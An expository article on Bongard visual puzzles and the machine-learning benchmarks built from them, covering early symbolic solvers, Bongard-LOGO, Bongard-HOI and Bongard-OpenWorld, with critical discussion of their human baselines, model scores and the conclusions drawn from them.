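# Bongard-LOGO, Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld: machine-learning benchmarks built on Bongard problems

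## Bongard's puzzles and the programs that tried to solve them before 2020

A Bongard problem is a visual puzzle made up of twelve small black-and-white pictures, six on the left and six on the right. The solver has to find a concept that the pictures on the left share and those on the right lack. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet researcher interested in automating visual perception, published the first hundred in 1967, in an appendix to a book on pattern recognition. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers used the format for three large tests of neural networks: Bongard-LOGO, with line drawings; Bongard-HOI, with photographs of people acting on objects; and Bongard-OpenWorld, with photographs and free-form concepts. In these benchmarks, the pictures that show the concept are called positive and the others negative.

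Problem 3 is one of the easiest. Each picture contains a single figure. The figures on the left are outlines and those on the right are solid black. Their shapes don't matter. Foundalis (2006) wrote a doctoral dissertation, *Phaeaco*, about a program for solving the puzzles, and also tested the puzzles on 31 students at Indiana University. Twenty-eight answered problem 3 correctly, in 8 seconds on average.

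The instructions to those students define a solution as a rule that is true of each picture on the left and false of each picture on the right. The rule may not mention where a picture stands within its block of six or describe the block as a whole. For example, "there is some black on the right" fails if even one picture on the right contains only white figures.

### Naming a rule and sorting a picture

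The students typed their answers in plain English. This is the naming task, the original form of the puzzle, in which the solver states the separating rule in words. The benchmarks replaced it with a classification task. The solver sees the twelve labelled pictures, called the support set, and another, unlabelled picture, called the query, and answers only whether the query is positive or negative. Random guessing scores 50%. Machine-learning researchers treat this task as few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples.

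A correct answer proves less in the classification task than in the naming task. A program that only counted black pixels would probably sort most queries for problem 3 correctly, without recognizing figures or outlines. But a script can mark a classification test, while a person has to read the answers to a naming test and decide which wordings to accept. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, a review of work on such tests, rates Bongard's puzzles harder than a similar set of sorting problems because the solver must describe the difference in words. It mentions only one recent attempt at the naming task, which did not use deep learning. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2025) later returned to the naming task and gave the original puzzles to vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text.

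### From Maksimov to Phaeaco

For decades, few people wrote programs to solve the puzzles. Linhares (2000) knew of hardly any published studies. Douglas Hofstadter made the puzzles known in the West through his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He sketched an architecture for solving them but never built it, and nothing followed for about fifteen years.

That history leaves out a Soviet program whose description was not available in English until 2003. The program in Maksimov's *A System for Teaching the Classification of Geometric Patterns* (1975) followed a design by Bongard himself. It took pictures on a grid of 45 by 64 points and applied simple operations to them: isolating a contour, filling it, splitting the picture into connected parts, and measuring a slope. It chained these operations until it found a sequence that produced a 1 for every picture in one class and a 0 for every picture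 in the other. Maksimov tested it on 48 problems composed for the purpose, most with four pictures a side, so the results don't directly show how well it would do on Bongard's hundred problems.

The experiments do give some idea of how loosely a few pictures constrain a rule. For one problem with only two labelled pictures, the program found sixty rules that separated them. Maksimov called the unnatural ones "superstitions", meaning rules that fit the training pictures but miss what a person would see in them. The program never found a superstition first in these experiments, which Maksimov attributed partly to its search reaching short descriptions before long ones.

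RF4, which Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano published in 1993, solved 41 of Bongard's 100 problems, each within a few seconds. This was the most of any early program. People translated every picture into a formula of first-order logic, so RF4 never received the pictures themselves. It then searched for another formula that was true of the pictures on only one side. For problem 6, which separates triangles from quadrangles, it found the rule that a figure with three angles belongs to class 1.

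Saito and Nakano did not print a complete example of the input, so Foundalis had to guess at one. An outlined triangle might be written as polygon(X) ∧ outlined(X) ∧ angles(X) = 3. But the same triangle appears in problem 85, where what matters is that the picture contains three lines, which this formula does not mention. Whoever writes the formula has to decide beforehand whether to mention lines, position, size or slope, and that decision reveals much of the answer. *Bongard Problems*, a 2003 web critique of RF4, argues that this is cheating, and that a formula long enough to avoid it would be unmanageable.

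Foundalis therefore gave Phaeaco only pixels as input. The program builds a description of each figure from them, measures how much each pair of descriptions differs, and groups similar ones. It then uses the averages and standard deviations of a group as the concept. The number of problems solved fell sharply. By November 2006 Phaeaco had solved fifteen problems at least once, but when run fifty times on each, it solved only ten of them about half the time or more. It solved problem 3 in every run, but solved problem 22, which depends on whether the figures in a picture have roughly equal areas, in only three.

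### A grammar for pictures

In *Solving Bongard Problems With a Visual Language and Pragmatic Constraints* (2024), Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel combined image input, as in Phaeaco, with rules in a formal language, as in RF4. They first released the work in a 2018 preprint, which sets out the grammar, the formulas and the result for each problem.

The system first uses ordinary image processing to find connected patches in a picture. It treats each patch as a figure and measures properties such as position, size, blackness, orientation, convexity and number of corners. It then applies fixed thresholds to decide, for example, whether a figure counts as solid.

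Next, a context-free grammar builds candidate rules. Such a grammar is a list of permitted substitutions, each of which replaces a symbol with a longer expression or a finished word. For problem 3 it can produce

LEFT: ∃(OUTLINE(FIGURES))

This expression reads from the inside out. FIGURES returns the set of all figures in a picture. OUTLINE keeps only the outlined ones. ∃ is true if that set is not empty, and LEFT means that the statement holds for all six pictures on the left and for none on the right. Four choices in the grammar produce the expression: a side, a type of statement, a filter and a kind of object. Other choices produce statements that there are exactly three figures, that some circles lie on a straight line, that one figure is inside another, or that the figures on one side are larger than those on the other.

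Many such rules separate the same twelve pictures, so the system ranks them by Bayesian inference:

P(R | E, G) ∝ P(E | R) × P(R | G)

R is a candidate rule, E the twelve pictures and G the grammar. The likelihood, P(E | R), is all or nothing: 1 if the rule is compatible with the pictures and 0 if it isn't. Any finer ranking has to come from the prior, P(R | G), which the researchers took from an earlier model of how people learn concepts:

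P(R | G) = ∏_Y β(C_Y(R) + 1) / β(1)

The product runs over the six kinds of symbol Y that the grammar can replace: the rule as a whole, statements, sets of objects, attributes, transformations and numbers. C_Y(R) counts how often the rule uses each of the options for Y, and β is the multinomial beta function. The formula assumes no initial preference among the options and averages over every set of probabilities they might have. If Y has K options and a rule uses Y once, the factor is 1/K. Each further choice multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so longer rules are less probable, although repeating an option lowers the probability less than using a new one.

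The highest-ranked rules for the left side of problem 3 show the arithmetic:

| Rule | In words | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| ∃(OUTLINE(FIGURES)) | there is an outlined figure | 0.16 |
| ∃(GET(FIGURES, HOLES)) | there is a hole in a figure | 0.07 |
| #(1, OUTLINE(FIGURES)) | there is exactly one outlined figure | 0.04 |
| #(1, GET(FIGURES, HOLES)) | there is exactly one hole | 0.02 |
| ∃(OUTLINE(OUTLINE(FIGURES))) | the first rule with a redundant filter | 0.02 |

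All five rules fit the pictures perfectly, so their shares differ only because of the prior. "Exactly one" requires choosing one of the grammar's four numbers, which cuts the share to a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.04. HOLES is one of two transformations, so the rule that uses it gets about half the share of the first. The best rule for the whole problem, with a share of 0.29, describes the right side as having darker figures than the left.

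The grammar allows too many expressions to list, so the program gets these shares by searching with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a probability distribution. At each step, it replaces one branch of a rule's expression with a branch generated at random from the grammar, then accepts or rejects the new rule based on both rules' scores. During the search, a rule that misplaces n pictures gets a likelihood of εⁿ instead of zero, so the sampler can pass through nearly correct rules to reach correct ones. The program discards the faulty rules at the end.

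For most problems, the program drew 300,000 samples in six separate runs of 50,000. It had to discard only 129 samples in problem 3. In problem 79, where the distinction is whether a dark circle is closer to a triangle or to an outlined circle, it discarded 225,140 and found no rule for the left side.

### Examples that someone chose

The likelihood includes a further condition based on how the examples were chosen, which the three researchers count among their main innovations. Models of concept learning often treat examples as random draws from a category, but Bongard composed each set of pictures so that a person could recover the concept from it. The researchers therefore call the puzzles communication problems, in which the solver can consider what a sensible sender would have shown. OEBP, an online collection of Bongard problems, similarly presents the format as a way to convey an idea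 without words, with counter-examples that quickly narrow down the possible rules.

The system gives a likelihood of zero to any rule that names a kind of figure absent from all twelve pictures, and to any rule about one thing inside another when no picture shows that. If Bongard had wanted to convey "there are circles or triangles", he would have put a circle in at least some of the pictures, so the solver can ignore every rule that mentions circles if none appears.

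In problem 6, the filter deletes the rule "there is a triangle or a circle" because the problem contains no circles. The rule is true of every picture on the left and false of every picture on the right, so on logic alone it would belong in the ranking. After filtering, "there is a triangle" has a share of 0.69. The surviving rules all have a likelihood of 1, so they keep their order, and they gain the probability that the deleted rules would have had. The filter also makes the search much faster, and the researchers could not get the system to work without it.

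Problem 71 shows that a program can separate the pictures without finding the intended rule. Every picture on the left has a figure inside a figure inside another figure, and no picture on the right has nesting that deep. A decision tree, which sorts items by comparing measurements with thresholds, can separate all twelve pictures by perimeter because the perimeters happen to differ. That rule has nothing to do with nesting, and it could easily misclassify a new picture with smaller nested figures. It is a superstition in Maksimov's sense. Someone who wanted to convey a length would have had no reason to draw figures inside figures.

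The grammar-based system ranks ∃(INSIDE(INSIDE(FIGURES))) first for problem 71, with a share of 0.20. This is only partly due to the pragmatic filter. The grammar has no attribute for perimeter, so the system cannot express the accidental pattern in perimeter. It still lists accidental rules that the grammar can express. One of them, for the right side of the same problem, is that there is exactly one enclosing figure far to the left, though its share rounds to zero.

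The filter is also cruder than the reasoning behind it. In problem 41, the left side shows outlined circles on a straight line, and the system gives "outlined circles in a line" and "outlined figures in a line" the same share, 0.11. A person might suspect that the designer drew only circles because the rule was about circles. The researchers considered a principle that would favor the more specific rule, but were unsure how to apply it here.

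### Thirty-five problems, out of 39 or out of 100

The researchers gave the system 39 of Bongard's problems. They left out those that require advanced computer vision, such as figures partly hidden behind others, or knowledge of the world, such as problem 100, which contrasts two letters in various fonts. They also left out problems whose answers the grammar could not express, to avoid adding words that would serve only one puzzle. In 35 of the 39 cases, all three researchers agreed that the top-ranked rules were reasonable. In the other four, the intended answer was among the top five rules on both sides, but a shorter rule ranked higher. For problem 27, where Bongard's answer for the right side is "more outline figures", the system ranked "more outlined figures than circles" higher.

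The researchers applied the word "reasonable" fairly loosely. The grammar has no term for a quadrangle, so for the right side of problem 6 the system answered that the figures have more corners than those on the left, and the researchers accepted this. In problem 47 (a triangle inside a circle, against a circle inside a triangle), it found that a triangle lies inside something and that a circle contains something, without connecting the two. The researchers acknowledged that other readers might judge the answers differently, and they published every result. They also concluded that, because of this, it is not easy to use Bongard problems to benchmark one system against another.

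The fair figure for comparison with the earlier programs is 35 of 100, because the researchers knew in advance that the system would fail on 61 of the problems. The system worked from actual images and still solved more than three times as many problems as Phaeaco could solve reliably. RF4 solved more, 41, but people had interpreted the images for it.

Depeweg and colleagues made more modest claims in their 2024 journal article than in their 2018 preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they reported "good agreement" with Bongard's own solutions and the largest fraction of problems solved so far. In the article, they reported "a reasonable agreement" for a subset of 35 problems and said that the approach is far from solving the puzzles as humans do. They also changed the term pragmatic reasoning to pragmatic constraints, which is more accurate because the filter only rules out candidate rules.

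All these programs relied on hand-built vocabularies, which lacked the concepts that many of the puzzles required. The *Index of Bongard Problems*, which sorts the puzzles by the concepts in their solutions, puts problem 3 under "outlined / filled" and problem 71 under "inside" and "recursion", all of which the grammar could express. It also has entries for the direction of a turn (problem 16), a narrow neck in a figure (18 to 20) and one object in front of another (45 and 46), but none of those problems was among the 39. Adding a word for each concept would have raised the number of problems solved without explaining much about how people acquire such concepts.

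A neural network could in principle learn the visual vocabulary from examples, as the preprint suggests, but a hundred puzzles are far too few to train one. Enthusiasts had drawn more over the years, but only a few hundred in all. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* points out that a network also can't rely on memorising a fixed list of rules, because every Bongard problem has its own rule, which the solver must be able to invent. Training a network on Bongard problems therefore required many new ones, with labels that a computer could check. Bongard-LOGO supplied 12,000 of them in 2020.

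## Bongard-LOGO, 2020: generated line drawings and the claim about human concept learning

Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020) used a computer to draw the problems in *Bongard-LOGO*. The name comes from LOGO, a programming language in which commands steer a "turtle" that draws a line as it moves. Each problem has seven positive and seven negative pictures. Six of each form the support set, and the remaining positive and negative pictures are the queries.

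### How a program becomes a puzzle

Every shape has an action program, which is a list of commands for the turtle. Each command draws a line or an arc and takes three arguments: a type, a length and an angle. The type sets the look of the stroke, which can be plain ("normal"), zigzag, or a row of small triangles, circles or squares. Length and angle are numbers between 0 and 1. One of the printed examples is a shape with six strokes, the third of which comes from this command:

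```
line(square, 0.500, 0.750)
```

The turtle moves straight ahead for half the maximum length, drawing a row of small squares, then turns by the given angle. In the examples published with the code, NVlabs' *Bongard-LOGO*, 0.250 means a right turn of 90 degrees and 0.500 means no turn, so 0.750 is a left turn of 90 degrees.

The software makes several positive pictures from one program by varying the starting point, the starting direction and the size. It makes a similar-looking negative by changing one command at random. If it changes the type in the command above from square to zigzag, the outline stays the same, but one edge becomes a zigzag instead of a row of squares, and only that edge separates the picture from the positives. A negative chosen to share part of the positive concept in this way is called a hard negative. Because size and position vary at random, a model is unlikely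 to succeed with an accidental rule like the one about perimeter in Bongard's problem 71.

Random commands often produce tangled lines, so the software rejects shapes whose strokes overlap heavily and tries again. It also picks lengths and angles from a few well-separated values, so that changing a command makes a noticeable difference.

### Three kinds of concept and four tests

In the 3,600 free-form problems, the concept is the action program. A shape has two to nine strokes, and a picture contains one or two shapes. In one example, all the positives show the same six strokes, which look a little like an ice cream cone.

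The 4,000 basic problems use a library of 627 shapes that people designed and named. Each problem's concept is one of these shapes or a pair of them, such as a fan and a trapezoid. The library stores the lengths and angles of each shape but not the stroke type, which the software chooses at random for each drawing. A zigzag edge, which matters in a free-form problem, is therefore irrelevant in a basic one.

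The 4,400 abstract problems use the same library, but each concept is an attribute that many shapes share, or a combination of two such attributes. The 25 attributes include convex, symmetric and "necked". Each concept appears in 20 problems with different shapes, so a model can't solve them by memorizing outlines.

Nie and colleagues used 9,300 problems for training, 900 for validation and 1,800 for testing. They divided the last group into four test sets, each with a different kind of novelty:

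- **Free-form (600 problems).** The programs are one command longer than the longest in training.
- **Basic (480).** The concepts are pairs of shapes that do not occur together as a concept in training.
- **Combinatorial abstract (400).** The concepts are 20 new pairs of attributes. Each attribute does occur in training.
- **Novel abstract (320).** The problems involve an attribute that training leaves out completely, having eight straight lines. Training does include other numbers of lines, so the researchers expected this to be an easy extrapolation.

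### The three claimed properties

Nie and colleagues chose this design to capture three properties of human cognition that they think standard image-recognition tests miss.

*Context-dependent perception* means that the right description of a figure depends on the pictures around it. The researchers' example is a figure with crossing strokes that appears in two problems. In one, the concept is "four straight lines", and a line counts as continuous where another crosses it. In the other, the concept is "six straight lines", and each crossing cuts a line in two. Nobody could choose between these descriptions from the figure alone. The researchers write this kind of perception as P(X, C), where X is the figure and C its context. An ordinary image classifier computes only P(X), so it labels a photograph of a cat without reference to any other photograph.

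*Analogy-making perception* means treating one thing as another. A trapezoid in a basic problem may be drawn entirely with rows of circles, which a person reads as straight edges. The researchers argue that this takes more than ignoring irrelevant variation, because the same circles can decide the answer in a free-form problem. The solver has to work out whether the stroke type matters. The support set usually makes that clear, since a stroke type that varies among the positives can't be part of the concept. Analogy-making in this benchmark is therefore largely a special case of context dependence.

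The last property is *perception with a few samples but infinite vocabulary*. People can recognize a free-form shape again without having a word for it, and no fixed list of categories covers all such shapes. "Infinite" is a slight exaggeration, because limits on the number of commands and the choice of lengths and angles make the number of possible programs finite, though far too large to memorize. The property also applies mainly to the free-form problems, since the abstract ones have a vocabulary of only 25 attributes.

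### ProtoNet and meta-learning

Six of the eight models in the main comparison used meta-learning, which trains a model on many small problems so that it learns new ones from few examples. One of the simplest is ProtoNet, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017).

ProtoNet starts with an image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features. The encoder in the Bongard-LOGO experiments produced 128 numbers for each picture. ProtoNet averages the features of the six positive pictures to get a positive prototype, and does the same for the negatives:

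c₊ = [f(x₁) + … + f(x₆)] / 6

Here f is the encoder and x₁ to x₆ are the positive pictures. For a query q, ProtoNet measures the distance d from f(q) to each prototype and converts the two distances into a probability:

P(positive) = exp(−d₊) / [exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋)]

If the distance is 1 to the positive prototype and 2 to the negative one, the probability that the query is positive is about 0.73. During training, an algorithm compares this probability with the correct label and adjusts the encoder slightly to make the correct answer more probable. It then repeats this on another problem with a different concept. After thousands of problems, the encoder should place pictures that share a concept close together, even if the concept is new. At test time the encoder no longer changes, and ProtoNet learns a new concept by computing two averages.

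Snell and colleagues assumed that the members of a class cluster around a single point. That worked very well for handwritten characters. ProtoNet identified new examples with 99.7% accuracy when given five examples of each of five unfamiliar characters. Bongard problems fit the assumption less well. The negatives in a basic problem show various other pairs of shapes, so their average may not represent anything in particular. The encoder also processes every picture separately, so the figure with crossing strokes gets the same 128 numbers whether the problem is about four lines or six.

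### What models and people scored

The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50. The human scores for abstract problems cover both abstract test sets together.

| Test set | ProtoNet | Best of the eight models | "Experts" | "Amateurs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 64.6 | 66.3 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| Basic | 72.4 | 73.3 | 99.3 | 90.0 |
| Combinatorial abstract | 62.4 | 63.9 | 90.7 | 71.0 |
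| Novel abstract | 65.4 | 65.4 | 90.7 | 71.0 |

The two models without meta-learning, a plain image classifier and WReN-Bongard, did worst. WReN-Bongard was adapted from a network for Raven's matrices, the intelligence-test puzzles in which one picks the picture that completes a pattern. It reached 78.7% accuracy on its training problems but only 50 to 54% on the test sets. Nie and colleagues concluded that meta-learning is crucial for generalizing to new concepts.

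The human scores come from 12 people, who each attempted 20 randomly chosen problems from each test set. The researchers first described the problem types and gave detailed instructions for solving each one, which normally took 30 to 60 minutes to absorb. They then split the participants into two groups of six by the total time each person spent on the instructions and the tasks. "Experts" were those who understood the instructions well and followed them carefully, and "amateurs" were those who skimmed or ignored them. The labels do not refer to earlier experience with such puzzles.

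This division greatly affects the result, because sorting people by how much care they took almost guarantees that one group will do better, and the researchers based their headline comparison on that group. The average of all 12 people on abstract problems is about 81%, ten points lower than the experts' score. The amateurs were only about six points ahead of ProtoNet on the scale used for the novel set. But on free-form and basic problems, even the amateurs were more than 16 points ahead of every model, so the choice of careful participants can't account for the whole gap.

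Nie and colleagues came closer with another model. They first trained its encoder to reconstruct the action program behind each picture, then trained it on the problems as before. It scored 68.2% on free-form problems, 75.7% on basic ones, and 67.4% and 71.5% on the two abstract sets. The last figure is slightly above the amateurs' 71.0%. In an NVIDIA blog post about the project, *Building a Benchmark for Human-Level Concept Learning and Reasoning*, the team took this as evidence of the "great potential" of combining neural networks with symbolic methods. The model beat the best of the others by about two to six points. But its training also included a correct program for every training picture, which the others lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of symbolic reasoning.

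### From low scores to missing cognition

Nie and colleagues wrote that the gap between models and people "implies these models fail to capture the core human cognition properties". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Solving Bongard-LOGO problems requires the three properties.
2. People solve the problems, so people have the properties.
3. The models score far below people.
4. Nothing except the lack of these properties explains the difference.
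5. Therefore the models lack them.

The researchers' examples mostly support premise 1, which would justify concluding that a model with a high score has the three properties. A low score is harder to interpret, because the problems also require other abilities, such as telling a zigzag from a row of triangles or recognizing a shape after rotation. A model could have all three properties and still fail because it lacks one of these abilities, so the conclusion depends on premise 4.

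In one experiment, the researchers generated a version of the benchmark consisting entirely of 12,000 free-form problems, which largely removed the need for context dependence and analogy-making. As they expected, scores rose, with the best model reaching 74.5%, compared with 66.3% on free-form problems in the original benchmark. Experts scored 92.1%, and the researchers inferred that an infinite vocabulary alone is difficult for the models.

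The new version also gave the models much more practice on the type of problem in the test, which may have contributed to the rise. The original benchmark had at most 3,000 free-form problems outside the test set. The best model on the new version was WReN-Bongard, which had barely beaten guessing on the original. This weakens the earlier conclusion that meta-learning is crucial, at least for this type of problem.

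The conclusion was also broader than the experiments, which covered a handful of methods, nearly all from few-shot learning. The paper's introduction and the blog post attribute the failure to "today's pattern recognition systems". In *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023) later argued that errors in setup had led researchers to underestimate neural networks on these tests.

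### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Bongard-LOGO* (2020) and published its four anonymous reviews. All four reviewers liked the dataset. Most of their objections amount to doubts about premise 4.

Reviewer 2 pointed out that standard image encoders were designed for photographs, while these pictures consist of thin black lines, so the encoder might fail before any reasoning began. Reviewer 1 asked whether the models had trouble seeing the pictures or reasoning about them. In response, the researchers used ordinary supervised learning to train the same kind of encoder to recognize two attributes, with 14,000 positive and 14,000 negative pictures for each. On new pictures, it scored 97.0% for "convex" and 97.1% for "have two parts".

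Both reviewers considered this objection answered. The experiment shows that thin lines don't prevent recognition of these two attributes, but not whether an encoder trained on Bongard problems, with twelve labelled pictures at a time, learns to represent them. It also didn't test fine distinctions between stroke types.

Reviewer 2 raised a related point about rotation. Bongard-LOGO rotates its shapes at random, so a solver has to recognize them in any orientation. Standard encoders are not built to do this, but specialized ones are, and the reviewer thought using one might improve the results a lot. The researchers did not test one. After reading their response, Reviewer 2 recommended acceptance but still suggested that they mention the need for rotation invariance in the paper. The published version says the problems require it but does not present it as a possible cause of the low scores.

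The same reviewer found the choices behind the test sets fairly arbitrary, and asked why the free-form programs had only one extra command and why eight straight lines was the attribute held out. The researchers could have held out each attribute in turn. They replied that these were basic cases that were already difficult for current methods. That is a fair reason not to make the tests harder, but it means that the "novel abstract" score is based on one attribute, and a closely related set of attributes appeared in training. Reviewer 2 didn't say in the update whether the reply was satisfactory. The reviewer had also asked why the submitted version mentioned "3-5 human subjects" instead of an exact number; the published study has 12.

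Reviewer 4 asked how older symbolic solvers would perform. The researchers considered them infeasible for thousands of problems, because such solvers need so much hand-built knowledge and had never fully solved even Bongard's original hundred. This argument is less convincing for Bongard-LOGO than for the original puzzles. Bongard-LOGO's abstract concepts come from a known list of 25 attributes, and each picture's action program already provides the kind of symbolic description that people had to write by hand for RF4. A symbolic solver given those programs would have had an unfair advantage over models working from pixels, but its score could have helped to separate difficulties of perception from those of reasoning. Reviewer 4 raised the paper's score after the response, saying that it had addressed "most of the concerns" but not specifying which.

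Several reviewers also objected to the paper's philosophical claims. In the submitted version, the researchers wrote that the benchmark challenged "objectivism and metaphysical realism" in image classification. Reviewer 4 doubted that the experiments demonstrated any metaphysical point and called the tone "overly grandiose". Reviewer 1 agreed in part but found the writing refreshing. In the meta-review, which sums up the four reports, NeurIPS asked for changes to the unnecessarily strong claims. The published paper omits the sentence about metaphysical realism but keeps the claim about core human cognition.

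Reviewer 3 did not update the review after the response. The reviewer had noted that Bongard-LOGO is in some ways narrower than Bongard's own set, for example in having no filled shapes, and had questioned whether line drawings were suitable for learning such concepts at all. People bring a lifetime of much richer visual experience to these puzzles, while the models had to learn every concept from the drawings. Reviewer 2 also pointed out that researchers can test visual reasoning on realistic pictures. Nie and colleagues had first tried to build their benchmark from photographs, but found that details they could not control made the concepts ambiguous.

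## Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld, 2022 and 2023: the format moves to photographs

Nie and colleagues had given up on photographs for Bongard-LOGO because a photograph usually contains several things that could pass for the concept. Four of them joined Jiang, Ma and colleagues to try photographs again in *Bongard-HOI* (2022). The group first considered using attributes, such as the color and shape of a bird's parts, but found that the labels were unreliable or took too much expertise to check. They chose human-object interactions (HOI) instead.

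Each concept is a triple ⟨person, action, object⟩, such as ⟨person, ride, bicycle⟩. The first term is always "person", so concepts differ only in their action and object. The photographs came from HAKE, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object and 117 actions. The researchers cropped each photograph around one interaction, which removed most competing concepts.

All the negatives are hard negatives, which show the same kind of object as the positives but a different action. If the positives show people washing dogs, the negatives might show people walking or feeding dogs, so a model can't tell the two sets apart by recognizing the dog alone.

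This design depends on knowing which actions a photograph does not show, and HAKE's labels were not complete enough for that. Someone eating a carrot, for example, is usually also holding it. In the *Supplementary for Bongard-HOI*, Jiang and colleagues describe how they gave each crop a single action. They merged actions that look alike, such as petting and scratching a cat, kept only "eat" where a person both holds and eats something, and divided holding a banana into two actions, depending on whether the person is about to eat it.

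The researchers say that the benchmark keeps the context dependence of Bongard's puzzles. In their example, a photograph of someone holding a cup without drinking is negative when the concept is drinking from a cup, and positive when the concept is holding a cup without drinking. This context dependence is weaker than in Bongard-LOGO, where the right description of a figure could change between problems, because the photograph has the same description in both problems and only the concept changes.

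### Four test sets and an "oracle"

The training set has more than 20,000 problems but only 118 concepts. Four test sets differ in whether the action and the object appear in training. The table gives accuracy in percent for Meta-Baseline (the best few-shot learner), a program the researchers called an oracle, and people.

| Action / object | Example | Problems | Meta-Baseline | Oracle | People |
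|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen / seen | wash bicycle | 4,476 | 56.45 | 59.50 | 87.21 |
| Seen / unseen | sit on bench | 4,562 | 56.02 | 64.38 | 90.01 |
| Unseen / seen | greet person | 3,291 | 55.60 | 63.10 | 93.61 |
| Unseen / unseen | shear sheep | 1,612 | 55.21 | 62.87 | 94.85 |
| Average | | | 55.82 | 62.46 | 91.42 |

The oracle uses HOITrans, a neural network that detects interactions in photographs. It had an advantage over the few-shot learners because its training covered every interaction in the benchmark, including those held out for testing. A fixed rule then turns its detections into an answer. One of the researchers' illustrations has the concept "eat donut". With invented detections, the rule works like this:

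1. List the interactions detected in the positives: "eat donut" in five photographs, "hold donut" in four and "carry backpack" in one.
2. Remove every interaction that the detector also found in a negative. If "hold donut" appears there, it goes.
3. Take the most frequent of the remaining interactions, "eat donut".
4. Call the query positive if the detector finds "eat donut" in it, and negative otherwise.

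Jiang and colleagues took the score of 62.46% as a sign that the benchmark "requires capabilities beyond perception", but the oracle's design suggests otherwise. With correct labels, all six positives would show the concept and no negative would, so the oracle's rule would solve every problem. The errors therefore come from the detector. In the failure the researchers illustrate, the rule finds the right concept, "eat cake", but the detector labels eating as holding in the query.

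The rule also magnifies the detector's mistakes, because one false report of "eat donut" in any of the six negatives eliminates the right answer. If the detector made that mistake in 5% of negatives, it would eliminate the right answer in about 26% of problems. A rule that compared how often each interaction appeared on the two sides would tolerate some of these errors. The low score shows that detection was unreliable and that this way of combining detections was fragile, but it doesn't show that the problems require any further kind of reasoning.

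### How well people did on Bongard-HOI

The human score comes from 35 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers call them amateurs, but selected them for their reliability in pilot studies. The workers saw some example interactions beforehand, and three of them attempted each test problem.

Jiang and colleagues dropped about 2.5% of the problems because all three testers got them wrong, which raised the reported human accuracy to 91.42%. Counting the dropped problems as errors lowers it to about 89% (0.975 × 91.42), still 33 points above Meta-Baseline and 27 above the oracle.

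The filter probably missed many unclear problems. If a problem is so ambiguous that everyone guesses, all three testers will be wrong only one time in eight. Raghuraman and colleagues later reported incorrect labels in the test set.

People did best on the test set with unseen actions and objects, which was meant to be the hardest. Nothing in the benchmark was new to the oracle, but it also did worst when both action and object were "seen", so that set probably contains harder concepts. Meta-Baseline's accuracy falls by only 1.2 points from the first row of the table to the last, but novelty may have lowered it by more than that, because the problems seem to get easier in other ways.

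### What the few-shot learners lacked

The few-shot learners received only the labels "positive" and "negative", so they had to learn about actions from the problems themselves. Most used an object detector to draw boxes around possible people and objects, and another network to compare the contents of the boxes in pairs. The detector often boxed irrelevant things, such as a bench in the background. ProtoNet produced no meaningful results with these boxes but scored 58.28% with the correct boxes from HAKE.

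Giving Meta-Baseline correct bounding boxes raised its accuracy from 55.82% to 58.30%, so errors in locating the person and the object explain little of the gap to human accuracy. The boxes don't identify what the person is doing, however. A model given correct boxes could still fail because it can't tell washing from feeding, or because it can't work out from twelve examples that washing is what matters, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

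The researchers also tested pretraining, or training the image encoder on other pictures beforehand. Without it, Meta-Baseline scored 54.23%. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted mostly by object, raised the score to 55.82% using its labels and 54.30% without them. Jiang and colleagues called pretraining "very helpful", which overstates gains of 1.6 and 0.07 points. The test was also narrow, because recognizing the object alone doesn't help with hard negatives.

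"Bongard-HOI" concluded that models need to combine perception and reasoning in one system and need better pretraining. Perception was clearly a problem, but the paper's comparisons give much less support for a separate failure of reasoning, because no model received reliable descriptions of the actions.

### Concepts from captions and crowd workers

Bongard-HOI has only 242 concepts, all of the same form. For *Bongard-OpenWorld*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) wanted concepts of any form that a short phrase could express. They began with Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million image descriptions from the web. A program reduced each caption to its main words. In an example from the team's conference slides, "food market showing the traditional food" became "food market traditional food".

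The program then counted sequences of two to five words. It took the three most frequent from each block of 300 captions instead of from the whole collection, which let in rarer phrases. Crowd workers added concepts that require what the researchers call commonsense, such as "a plate of high-calorie food" and "a man without beard". These make up about a quarter of all the concepts. Some, such as "ceramic bowl", are no harder to see than the concepts taken from captions.

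ChatGPT wrote the descriptions for the photographs. The researchers' instructions used the concept "bird fly" as an example. ChatGPT had to write ten positive sentences that kept both words and added distractors, such as "a bird fly over the river", so that the positives would not look alike. For the hard negatives, it had to write ten sentences that each lacked one part of the concept, such as "a bird perched on a branch" or "an airplane fly over mountains".

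Annotators chose from the sentences, searched the web for matching photographs and assembled the problems. People then checked the results. In one problem, the concept is "rubber kayak in the water". Some negatives show a rubber kayak out of the water, and others show a different boat in the water, so the solver has to identify both parts of the concept.

Bongard-OpenWorld has 1,010 problems, each with its own concept, split into 610 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Each problem has two queries, so a test score is based on 400 answers, and chance alone could easily move a score near 60% by a few points. The photographs are also disappearing from the web. In *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) could retrieve all the pictures for only 44 of the 200 test problems.

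### Queries that resemble the wrong side

Wu and colleagues chose the queries with CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on images and their captions. CLIP gives a picture and a matching text similar features, so photographs with similar content also tend to have similar features. Annotators supplied several candidate queries for each side. The researchers averaged the CLIP features of the six positives and picked the positive candidate farthest from that average. They did the same for the negatives.

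They measured the effect with a simple solver that compares a query's features with those of the twelve labelled photographs and picks the side with the higher average similarity. The solver scored only 10.5% with features from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. It scored 15.0% with features from DINO, an encoder trained without captions, so the selection misled more than one kind of encoder.

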